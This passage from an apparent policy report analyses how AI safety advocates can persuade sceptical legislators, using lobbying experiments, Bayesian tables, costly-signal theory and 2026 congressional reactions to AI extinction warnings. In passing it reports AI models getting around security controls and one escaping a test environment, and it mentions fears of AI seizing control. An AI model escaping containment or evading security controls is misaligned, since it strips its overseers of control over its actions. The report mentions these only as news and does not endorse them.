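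Another of Zelizer's experiments did involve both parties. A bipartisan caucus of first-term members drew bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Legislators in this chamber gave less support to the other party's bills than to their own party's, even when the sponsors' views were equally close to theirs. Discussing a bill nearly eliminated this gap, and cosponsorship rose most among members of the party opposing the sponsor's. Zelizer tentatively suggests that members know least about the other party's bills and so have the most to learn from discussing them.

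### Meals, phone calls and think tanks

Changing the setting can also change the response. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues had a lobbying firm randomly divide California's legislators into three groups. The lobbyist asked to meet one group in their offices and another in a restaurant, and did not approach the third. At the meetings, which were often with staff, the lobbyist asked that the legislator support a state policy and say so on social media. According to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, legislators whom the lobbyist met socially supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups.

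Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same experiment at 12 points. The larger figure may cover only the legislators who came to a meal, and the smaller one everyone the lobbyist was supposed to invite. Either is a big effect for a change of venue, but it is hard to interpret as a gain in credibility, because the lobbyist had the same interest in the policy at the restaurant as in the office. The guests may have listened more closely, or they may have posted a message to be polite to their host. Social meetings also had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the group's, so the sceptics were again mostly unmoved.

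Yan (2020), as Camp and colleagues summarise the work, found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, while calls from constituents may have persuaded some. Bergan (2015) found in another randomised experiment that legislators who got at least one call from a constituent supporting a bill were 11 to 12% more likely to support it. But a constituent's call also shows that a voter cares about the bill, which an employee's call can't do. Legislators may respond to that political information and still doubt every claim about the policy.

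*More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) asked 436 congressional staffers how they would handle an imagined request, and varied who made it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staff were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. But they were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. The effect seemed strongest among committed partisans. A warning about AI might therefore have more influence in a conservative office if it came from a conservative think tank.

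Staff also thought that information from such a think tank represented constituents' opinions. This is strange, since think tanks have no constituents, and congressional staff in the survey described earlier were less generous to letters from a citizens' group. Staff may treat a shared ideology as a general sign of reliability. That is partly sound for policy claims, since a shared ideology suggests less bias, but it is much weaker evidence about public opinion. The requests were imaginary, so the staffers' answers show only what they expected to do.

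### Why lobbyists work with their friends

If outsiders struggle to persuade legislators who disagree with them, it makes sense that lobbyists seldom try. As mentioned earlier, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly subsidise the work of offices that already agree with them, rather than trying to change minds.

Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant. If an office spends ten hours a week on AI, and a safety group's research and drafting double what it gets done in each hour, the office gains the equivalent of ten extra hours. A sceptic's office that spends no time on AI gains nothing, because it has no work to double. This would explain why lobbyists concentrate on their supporters, and why offices regularly seek out think tanks that, like many AI safety groups, have no campaign money to give and few members to mobilise.

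Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion happens but think the conditions for it are uncommon. Two later models give it a larger role, and in both, allies do the persuading. In Schnakenberg's *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (2017), getting access to legislators takes resources, so a group prefers to give its friends information that helps them win over less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020) assumes that the group can meet any legislator, and finds that it may still choose to go through a friendly one. The group shows her hard evidence, and if she then endorses the bill, her colleagues learn that it is better than they had thought.

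Whether a colleague's endorsement persuades a sceptic depends on the colleague's own threshold for supporting the bill. On the scale used earlier, a risk's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the sceptic will vote for the bill only if he expects the severity to be above 0.7. The advocate would want the bill at anything above 0.1, so he can infer from her support only that the expected severity is 0.55. The table shows what happens if a colleague sees the evidence and endorses the bill whenever the severity is above her own threshold.

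| Colleague's threshold | How often she endorses | Severity the sceptic then expects | His vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.55 | No |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.65 | No |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 | Yes |

The colleague who agrees completely with the advocate is no help, since the sceptic learns no more from her than from the advocate. The colleague with a threshold of 0.60 is convincing, but she says "no" more often than she needs to. The advocate does best with the colleague at 0.45, or with one slightly closer to the advocate's own view whose threshold is still above 0.40. Awad's main result is that groups want the friendliest legislator who is still moderate enough to persuade the others. When groups on both sides compete, they have to settle for more moderate intermediaries.

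The sceptic benefits less from this than the advocate does. If he could examine the evidence himself, he would vote for the bill only when severity was above 0.7, which is 30% of the time. By relying on the colleague at 0.45, he votes for it 55% of the time, including many cases in which he would have voted no had he known the facts. He is still better off on average than if he had ignored her, but he gets only about a third of the benefit of seeing the full evidence. A sceptic who hears a well-chosen colleague praise an AI bill therefore has good reason to ask what evidence she has seen.

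### Briefing a sceptic or equipping a colleague

Suppose an AI safety group can spend a week either briefing a sceptical legislator itself or working with a colleague he trusts. He gives the danger a 10% chance of being real and would support the group's bill only above 20%. In the example from the beginning of this report, the advocate's warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raised his estimate to about 14%, so a direct briefing would not win his vote. If he thinks the colleague would warn him of about 80% of real dangers and 20% of unreal ones, her warning has a ratio of 4 and raises his estimate to 31%. The group should choose to work with her even if there is only a one-in-three chance that she will be convinced and speak to him.

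That holds only if she judges the evidence herself. If she repeats whatever the group gives her, she will sound the alarm exactly when the group does, and her warning is worth 1.5, the same as the group's. The sceptic may not notice at first, but he will if he asks her a question and she has to call the group for the answer. So the group has to give her material she can test, including the weak points, and accept that she may turn it down.

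Senator Tillis objected to calling the danger a hoax but still wanted industry to take the lead. Other Republicans might find it informative if a Republican like him endorsed an AI bill. For an office that relies on its staff, the best messenger might be a committee aide or a think tank on the sceptic's own side. If legislators mostly seek advice when a bill reaches the floor, as Zelizer's officemates did, the group should brief the colleague before then.

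Except for the discussions in the first-term caucus, the field experiments give little hope of persuading firm opponents. Staff briefings in the Southern chamber worked mainly on legislators who already leaned towards the sponsor, and those bills were about veterans, whom everybody wanted to help. On a divisive AI bill, a trusted messenger will probably have the most effect on members who are undecided or mildly doubtful. The caucus discussions would be worth repeating with AI proposals. Meeting sceptics directly also has uses that these studies didn't measure, such as learning what they object to.

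### Advisers paid for by advocates

Besides equipping an existing insider, a group can provide one. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Fortune's summary of the investigation (2023) called the influence covert and quoted Politico's account of critics who feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies now.

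Some of these advisers came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes it as a non-profit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder, Open Philanthropy, was also an early backer of OpenAI. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replies that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

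Horizon's reply only partly answers the charge. People who are already worried about AI are probably more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy, so the fellows could lean one way even if nobody selects them for it. They could still be right, and still be useful to an office that knows about the lean. Critics also disagree about which way the fellows lean. Stretton spoke of the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress, while a legislator who dislikes regulation would worry that the fellows want too much of it.

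Even a modest suspicion can badly damage the credibility of an adviser whom a legislator regards as neutral. Suppose the legislator trusts a staffer as much as he trusted the neutral expert in the earlier example, whose 10% false-alarm rate meant that a warning raised his belief from 10% to 50%. He then learns that an advocacy funder pays the staffer's salary, and thinks there is some chance that the staffer has the advocate's false-alarm rate of 60%.

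| Chance that the staffer is really an advocate | False alarms he expects | His belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 35% | 22% |
| 100% | 60% | 14% |

A one-in-five suspicion removes nearly half of what the warning had added to the legislator's belief. The loss is so large because the staffer's credibility came from rarely raising false alarms. If the legislator thinks that programmes with an agenda are more likely to hide their funding, reading about it in a newspaper should make him more suspicious than hearing it from the fellow on the first day. These results come from the arithmetic, and neither the press reports nor the experiments measured how much legislators' trust in a fellow falls.

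Zelizer's case gives some reason to think that an outsider working inside a legislature can stay credible. He came from a university, had his own research purpose and still had an effect. But he gained nothing if a bill passed, and he criticised the one that was badly drafted. A fellow can earn similar trust by sometimes advising against what the funder would like, but the host office, which sees the work every day, is better placed to notice this than a reporter or a colleague in another office. The fellow may therefore keep the trust of his own office while losing that of the sceptics it is trying to convince.

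In September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms. The quotation marks in the title show that the accusation is mainly about the groups' claim to be independent. A group that calls itself independent is asking legislators to discount its claims less. If they later decide that the word was misleading, they may discount those claims more than if the group had named its backers from the start.

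Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own experts, who would owe nothing to a donor with a position on AI. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported in November that members had again introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. The partisan pattern in hearing witnesses suggests, though, that public funding would not guarantee trust.

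## Speaking against one's own interest

A legislator who can't find a neutral source can still learn a great deal from a biased one if it says something its bias would not lead it to say. He learns very little when an oil company tells him that a pipeline is safe, but he should probably believe the company if it tells him that the pipeline leaks. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) uses a model of political advice to show that a rational politician may even have reason to seek out biased advisers.

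### Why a reluctant source persuades

Suppose an industry group is inclined to deny that AI is dangerous. It warns of a danger 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not, so its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 10. A legislator who thought a danger was 10% likely to be real would raise that to about 53% after hearing a warning. In 1,000 cases, 100 of the dangers would be real. The group would warn about 50 of those and 45 of the other 900, so just over half of its warnings would be right.

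The table compares this group with the eager advocate and the neutral expert from the first example, and with a source even more reluctant to warn.

| Source | Warns if real | Warns if unreal | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager advocate | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Neutral expert | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Reluctant industry group | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
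| Very reluctant source | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |

The industry group misses half of all real dangers and the expert misses only a tenth, but the group's warnings are slightly more convincing because it hardly ever raises a false alarm. Its silence is much weaker evidence, because it often stays quiet about real dangers too.

Which adviser is most useful depends on where the legislator starts. Suppose he will vote for a bill only if he thinks the danger is at least 20% likely. If he starts at 10%, he is set to vote no. The eager advocate's warning raises his estimate only to 14%, but the industry group's warning would change his vote. A second legislator with the same threshold starts at 40% and is set to vote yes. If the industry group says nothing, his estimate falls to 26% and he still votes yes, but if the eager advocate says nothing, it falls to 14% and he votes no. Each legislator gets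 more use out of the adviser who shares his leaning, because only that adviser can surprise him enough to change his vote.

Calvert concluded that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker will choose sources that lean his way. Psychologists often treat this "selective exposure" as a failure of reasoning. In the example, the neutral expert would serve both legislators better than either biased source. But a legislator who started at 10% and needed 60% to act would ignore the expert's warning and act on one from the very reluctant source.

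In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied the idea to three historical foreign policy decisions. Leaders have to answer for their foreign policy mistakes, so they benefit when an adviser who usually favours a policy opposes it. This implies that a sceptical legislator who listens mainly to people hostile to regulation may be relying on them to tell him when something is seriously wrong, rather than being closed-minded. An AI safety advocate who convinces one of these people has done more than she could by meeting the legislator herself.

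### Experiments with unexpected endorsers

Two experiments tested this on the American public. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) examined false rumours about the 2010 health-care law, including the claim that it set up "death panels" to decide who would get treatment. Participants read the rumour, and some also read a correction from a Republican, a Democrat or a nonpartisan source. Republicans had opposed the law, so a Republican who defended it against a rumour was speaking against his party's interest. The Republican's correction worked best, and it worked on people of different political views.

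Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, compared corrections of false claims about climate science from Republicans, Democrats and scientists without a party label. The corrections from Republicans did the most to bring people's views closer to the scientific consensus.

A Republican reader might trust a Republican speaker because they share a party, whether or not the statement is surprising. Democrats had no such loyalty, so their responses are more useful evidence, and Berinsky's Republican persuaded them too. Berinsky also found that repeating a rumour makes people more likely to believe it, so a correction that restates the claim at length can backfire.

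Neither experiment involved legislators, who know much more than survey participants do about the people they listen to. A participant sees a party label, but a senator may know that a colleague is retiring, has a data centre in his state or has quarrelled with the president. This knowledge could make an unexpected statement more convincing or remove the surprise. The experiments also corrected claims that the best available evidence already contradicted, whereas AI warnings mostly concern events that have not happened.

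### The argument for believing AI companies

Supporters of AI regulation often apply the same reasoning to the companies that build AI. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Regulation would cost AI companies money.
2. A company that warns of catastrophe makes regulation more likely, so its warning is against its interest.
3. Companies rarely speak against their interest unless they believe what they are saying.
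4. Legislators should therefore take the warning seriously.

Even if the first three steps hold, they show only that the company is sincere. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, so a company's staff could be honest and still overestimate the danger. But most of the political fight has been over the first step.

By September 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all called on the Trump administration to lower regulatory barriers, according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). When a company that normally asks for fewer rules asks for more, it looks like the reluctant source in the table, and legislators should pay attention.

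David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", thought Anthropic stood to gain from regulation. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

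The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing". Clark said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed a state law only because Congress had not acted. He also argued for simple rules with thresholds that would protect start-ups.

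Thresholds that exempt start-ups affect whether a large company's support for a rule is evidence that it believes in the danger. Suppose a reporting rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and 40% for a start-up that sells $50 million. If enough start-ups close to bring the large company $30 million in extra profit, the rule leaves it $10 million better off, and its support is no evidence that it believes in the danger. If the rule exempts start-ups, the large company still pays $20 million but doesn't gain from driving them out of business.

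Clark therefore answers the charge about start-ups quite well, but he doesn't rule out an advantage over rivals of Anthropic's own size. A company that already publishes its safety practices can easily comply with a transparency law, while a competitor that doesn't may have to change how it works. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Those responses could mean that Anthropic cared more about safety, that it could comply more easily, or both. Sacks wasn't a neutral judge either, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups and the administration he worked for opposed state regulation.

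### How legislators received the warnings of September 2026

The biggest test of this argument came in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) describes what followed. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would not take the company public that year "given everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

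Several Republican senators took this as a reason to trust the companies less. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning the pursuit of profit through government favours. He thought the companies wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida recalled businesses asking him for regulation when he was governor, and said the request meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

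This reaction can be rational. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI company is reluctant to warn, like the industry group in the table, and a 20% chance that it profits from alarm and behaves like the eager advocate. After a warning, his belief in the danger rises only to 29%, rather than the 53% it would reach if he were sure the company was reluctant. His suspicion that the company profits from alarm rises from 20% to 62%, because such companies would issue far more warnings. A warning that executives expect to prove their sincerity can therefore make a mildly suspicious listener much more suspicious.

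Theoretical work on biased sources points to the same problem. The argument in *The value of biased information* depends on knowing which way a source is biased, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) finds that biased sources with unknown preferences are less informative than unbiased or well-aligned ones. Requiring advisers to disclose their interests can help reveal their bias, but *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) points out that it can also make them less willing to share what they know, and less willing to investigate in the first place. Similarly, an AI company has less reason to look for bad news if it expects legislators to discount any it reports.

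Scott also objected to the gap between what the companies said and what they did, telling Raw Story that people with families should not be building a thing they expect to kill them. The usual reply is that one company can't make AI safe by stopping alone, since its rivals would carry on. That reply is coherent, but it also means that a company can issue the warning without giving up its business, so the warning goes against its interest less than it seems to.

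Some on the left were just as suspicious. Wimbish and Dayen wrote in *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending so much investment that their finances might explain the calls for a slowdown. They noted Amodei's suggestion that the largest AI companies should be allowed to coordinate, and called the companies' plans for a joint standards body "cartelization". Competition law is partly meant to stop large firms from agreeing to compete less, so a coordinated slowdown could suit the leading companies even if the danger were imaginary.

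None of these critics showed that the companies were insincere. A company can believe AI is dangerous and also prefer the remedy that suits it best. Doubts about motives also didn't end discussion of legislation. Budd still wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety, and Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with a Democrat during the same weeks.

### Which positions would cost a company something

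A company risks very little by calling for regulation in general terms, because nobody knows what the rules will require. Legislators learn more from the specific rules it supports.

| Rule a company might support | What it would lose | How it might still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Little, if it already writes them | Rivals have to change their practices |
| Outside audits | Secrecy about its methods and failures | Smaller rivals can't afford the auditors |
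| Liability for harm | More, the more people use its models | Only rich companies can survive a large claim |
| A slowdown for all companies | Delayed products | The leaders keep their lead and spend less |
| Limits on its own models only | Customers, who go to its rivals | Mainly through a better public image |

The last row gives the clearest test, though no company is likely to ask Congress for such a law. Legislators can approximate this test by asking a company whether it would still support a rule that exempted all smaller companies, or one that applied to its own models first.

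Audits are also a useful test because the industry plainly dislikes them. A House draft would make large AI developers hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections that the audits could put trade secrets at risk. A large developer that backed these terms in full would be accepting a real burden, and its motive could not be to hamper start-ups, because the rule doesn't cover them.

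OpenAI spoke against its own interest to some extent in 2026. It asked Congress for mandatory national rules, one of which would require developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. OpenAI had just had this problem itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The company also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, as the Washington Examiner reported in *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

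OpenAI's support for the reporting rule counts for more than a speech about extinction, because the rule would expose the company's own failures. But OpenAI's incidents were already public, and its competitors would have to report theirs too. The California endorsements count for more if the law makes assessments compulsory, because a company gives up much less when the law only sets standards for them.

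### OpenAI and Anthropic in the Senate talks

The two companies took different positions on the bill that Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to LaCasse, writing for the privacy association IAPP, people close to the negotiations said the resignation at Anthropic had largely motivated the talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one idea under discussion, a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

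Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. The financial news service Newsquawk later relayed a report from the congressional news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* as "frustrated" by the lack of agreement.

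Neither company was clearly speaking against its own interest. Anthropic's objection that the rules would be too weak appears to go against its interest more clearly than OpenAI's support does, but a company that wanted no law could make the same objection to every bill with a chance of passing. OpenAI's support is ambiguous because a duty that companies can satisfy with paperwork would cost them much less than one that let injured people sue, and a mild federal law could save a company money if it replaced stricter state laws.

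The companies' conduct in California helps to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic supported SB 53, a binding law, before it passed, when its support could still make a difference. That counts against the idea that it rejects bills merely to delay. OpenAI's support for the four California bills counts against the idea that it wanted a federal law only to avoid state regulation. A senator who wanted to know more could ask each company to put in writing the strictest version of the bill it would support, then see whether it backed that version when it came up for a vote.

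An advocate can use the same distinction when she chooses what evidence to bring to a sceptical legislator. Legislators can easily dismiss executives' predictions of catastrophe as marketing. A company's admission that its model escaped a test environment is harder to dismiss that way, because it embarrasses the company in front of its customers. The advocate's own admission that a danger is milder than she feared is credible for the same reason.

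### When the interest is a party's

Republican politicians normally put their own interests at risk when they contradict a Republican president. On 14 September 2026, President Trump dismissed as a "HOAX" the idea that AI would seize control or wipe out humanity, along with "all other things bad", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. MS NOW called this "an unusually broad break" with the president, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

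The president's claim was so broad that a lawmaker could reject it without believing in any catastrophe. Someone who worried only about fraud or children's use of chatbots would also have to disagree that "all other things bad" were a hoax. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said only that lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Kennedy's remark is better evidence than Van Drew's that concern about loss of control had reached Republicans.

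House Speaker Mike Johnson defended President Trump by saying that he was only denying that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson also suggested that the alarm had to do with the coming election: "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up."

The election also gave Republicans a reason to sound worried. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about politics rather than about whether AI is dangerous. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports a CNN polling analysis that found Trump far out of step with voters on AI. Sargent (2026), in *Trump's Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP's Midterm Strategy*, describes how the president's posts had hampered Republican efforts to appear concerned about the technology. A Republican strategist had advised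 the party's candidates to show voters that they "do not side with Big Tech", according to a memo that the news site NOTUS reported.

A Republican member's willingness to contradict the president is much weaker evidence of danger when breaking with the president has become popular, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that loyalty is the only pressure on the member, and that he would contradict the president 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a colleague who had thought the danger 10% likely would now think it 40% likely. If unfavourable polls raised the member's figures to 45% and 20%, the ratio would drop to 2.25, and the colleague's belief would rise from 10% to only 20%.

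Members also differed in how much they risked. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina made one of the bluntest statements, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact notes that he was not running for re-election. He could speak more freely because he had less to fear from the president, which also means he risked less by speaking. Van Drew and Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, had stayed close to Trump on most issues, so their disagreement was more surprising.

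Tillis also explained why he was convinced, saying that anyone telling the president it was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. A Republican who already suspects those companies of rent-seeking would learn little from this, because the evidence comes from them.

Few of the Republicans who rejected the word "hoax" committed to a particular law. One who did, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had introduced a bill with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. MS NOW's count also leaves out how many Republicans declined to comment or agreed with the president. A dozen is a small share of the party's members in Congress, but enough for an advocate to find a Republican who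 can introduce her to a doubtful colleague.

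## Costly signals such as resignations, spending and letters

Most advocates can't speak against their own interest, because they want the law they ask for, but they can make a sacrifice to speak. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn people probably believes the warning, and a voter who takes a day off work to see her representative probably cares about the subject. Economists call such acts costly signals and have worked out when an observer can learn from them.

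### When a cost is informative

The idea of costly signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains why employers might pay more for educated workers even if their education taught them nothing useful. Suppose some workers produce output worth 2 and others produce output worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the less productive ones 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. That is worthwhile for the more productive workers, who spend 0.75, but not for the less productive ones, who would have to spend 1.5. Only the more productive workers study, so employers can rely on the diploma to identify them.

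For a signal to show who has a quality, sending it must be worthwhile for people who have that quality but not for people who lack it.

Potters and van Winden applied the condition to interest groups in *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (1992). The group in their model pays the same cost whatever the facts are, but gains more from the law in one situation than in the other. Suppose a law is worth 10 to an AI safety group when a danger is real, and still worth 4 when it is not, because winning brings prestige and donations.

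| Cost of the signal | If the danger is real | If it is not | What the legislator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Pays | Often pays too | Little or nothing |
| Between 4 and 10 | Pays | Doesn't pay | Whether the danger is real |
| Above 10 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Nothing |

The top row is less obvious than the others. Suppose the cost is 1, and a legislator thinks the danger is 10% likely but needs 20% to vote for the law. If he voted yes whenever the group paid, it would always pay, and he would learn nothing. In the model's most informative equilibrium, the group always pays when the danger is real, and pays in four cases out of nine when it is not. In 1,000 cases, that means 100 payments when the danger is real and 400 when it is not, so a payment raises his estimate to exactly 20%. He then votes yes a quarter of the time, which is just often enough for the group to break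 even when it pays and the danger is not real.

When the danger is real, a signal that costs 1 gains the group 1.5 on average, because the legislator believes the group a quarter of the time and being believed is worth 10. If the signal cost 5, the legislator would believe the group every time, and the group would gain 5. An honest group can therefore be better off when lobbying is more expensive.

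In this example the group knows whether the danger is real. An AI safety advocate only has an opinion about it, and her sacrifice can prove at most that she holds that opinion sincerely or cares about it intensely. The advocate in the first example of this report warned about 90% of real dangers and 60% of unreal ones. Suppose half of her false alarms are honest mistakes and the other half are warnings she doesn't believe. If having to make a sacrifice deters only the warnings she doesn't believe, she warns about only 30% of unreal dangers, and her warning raises the legislator's belief from 10% to 25% instead of 14%. A warning from the neutral expert raises it to 50%.

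A sacrifice will make an advocate more credible to legislators who suspect her of raising false alarms for money, but not to those who think all her false alarms are honest mistakes.

### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four types. It is mainly about how governments and companies can show one another what they intend to do with AI, but the types also apply to advocates.

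| Type | When the sender pays | What an advocate could do | Who would avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if she breaks a public commitment | Announce which test result would make her drop a proposal | Someone who wants the law whatever the result |
| Sunk cost | At the start, for good | Resign before her shares are hers to keep | Someone who doubts the danger |
| Instalment cost | Bit by bit, in the future | Let an outsider score her predictions every year | Someone who expects to be wrong |
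| Reducible cost | At the start, but she can earn it back | Build a safety test that companies may later pay to use | Someone who thinks it will find nothing |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if she backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but resignations poorly, because someone who has resigned has already suffered the loss, whether or not she later changes her mind.

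The costly signal that suits an honest advocate best is a promise that would hurt her to break, because she expects to keep it and so lose nothing. Suppose a group promises to stop campaigning for mandatory bioweapons testing if outside testers can't get any leading model to give useful help with bioweapons within two years. The group risks little if it puts the chance of that at 5%, but if it privately put the chance at 60%, it would probably find a reason not to make the promise. The promise only works if someone remembers it in two years, so the group should make it in writing to a particular legislator.

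CSET also warns that signals can contradict each other. If a researcher resigns over safety and then joins a rival AI company, a legislator may reasonably pay more attention to the new job than to the resignation. Joining a non-profit is a smaller problem, although the salary there replaces part of what she gave up.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (New York Times, 2024). After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back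 anyone's vested shares.

Kokotajlo may therefore have lost much less than he was prepared to lose. That hardly affects the signal, which depends on what he expected when he refused to sign. A person with no criticism to make would have signed and kept the money, so his refusal showed that he had something to say and valued the freedom to say it at more than $1.7 million, but not that his forecasts were right.

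Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, according to *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors thought it could be worth $2 trillion. The timing makes his resignation more informative, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, issued the same warning and kept the first of the shares.

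His sacrifice was still smaller than it might sound. Mills gives no figure for the shares, and a researcher with his experience could easily find another well-paid job. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he kept his shares in OpenAI and might still gain from a higher valuation there. But he criticised both companies, and if his warning led to strict rules, they would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares.

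### How Congress responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session.

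House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill about data centres. That Thursday, President Trump said he had no such worries about AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

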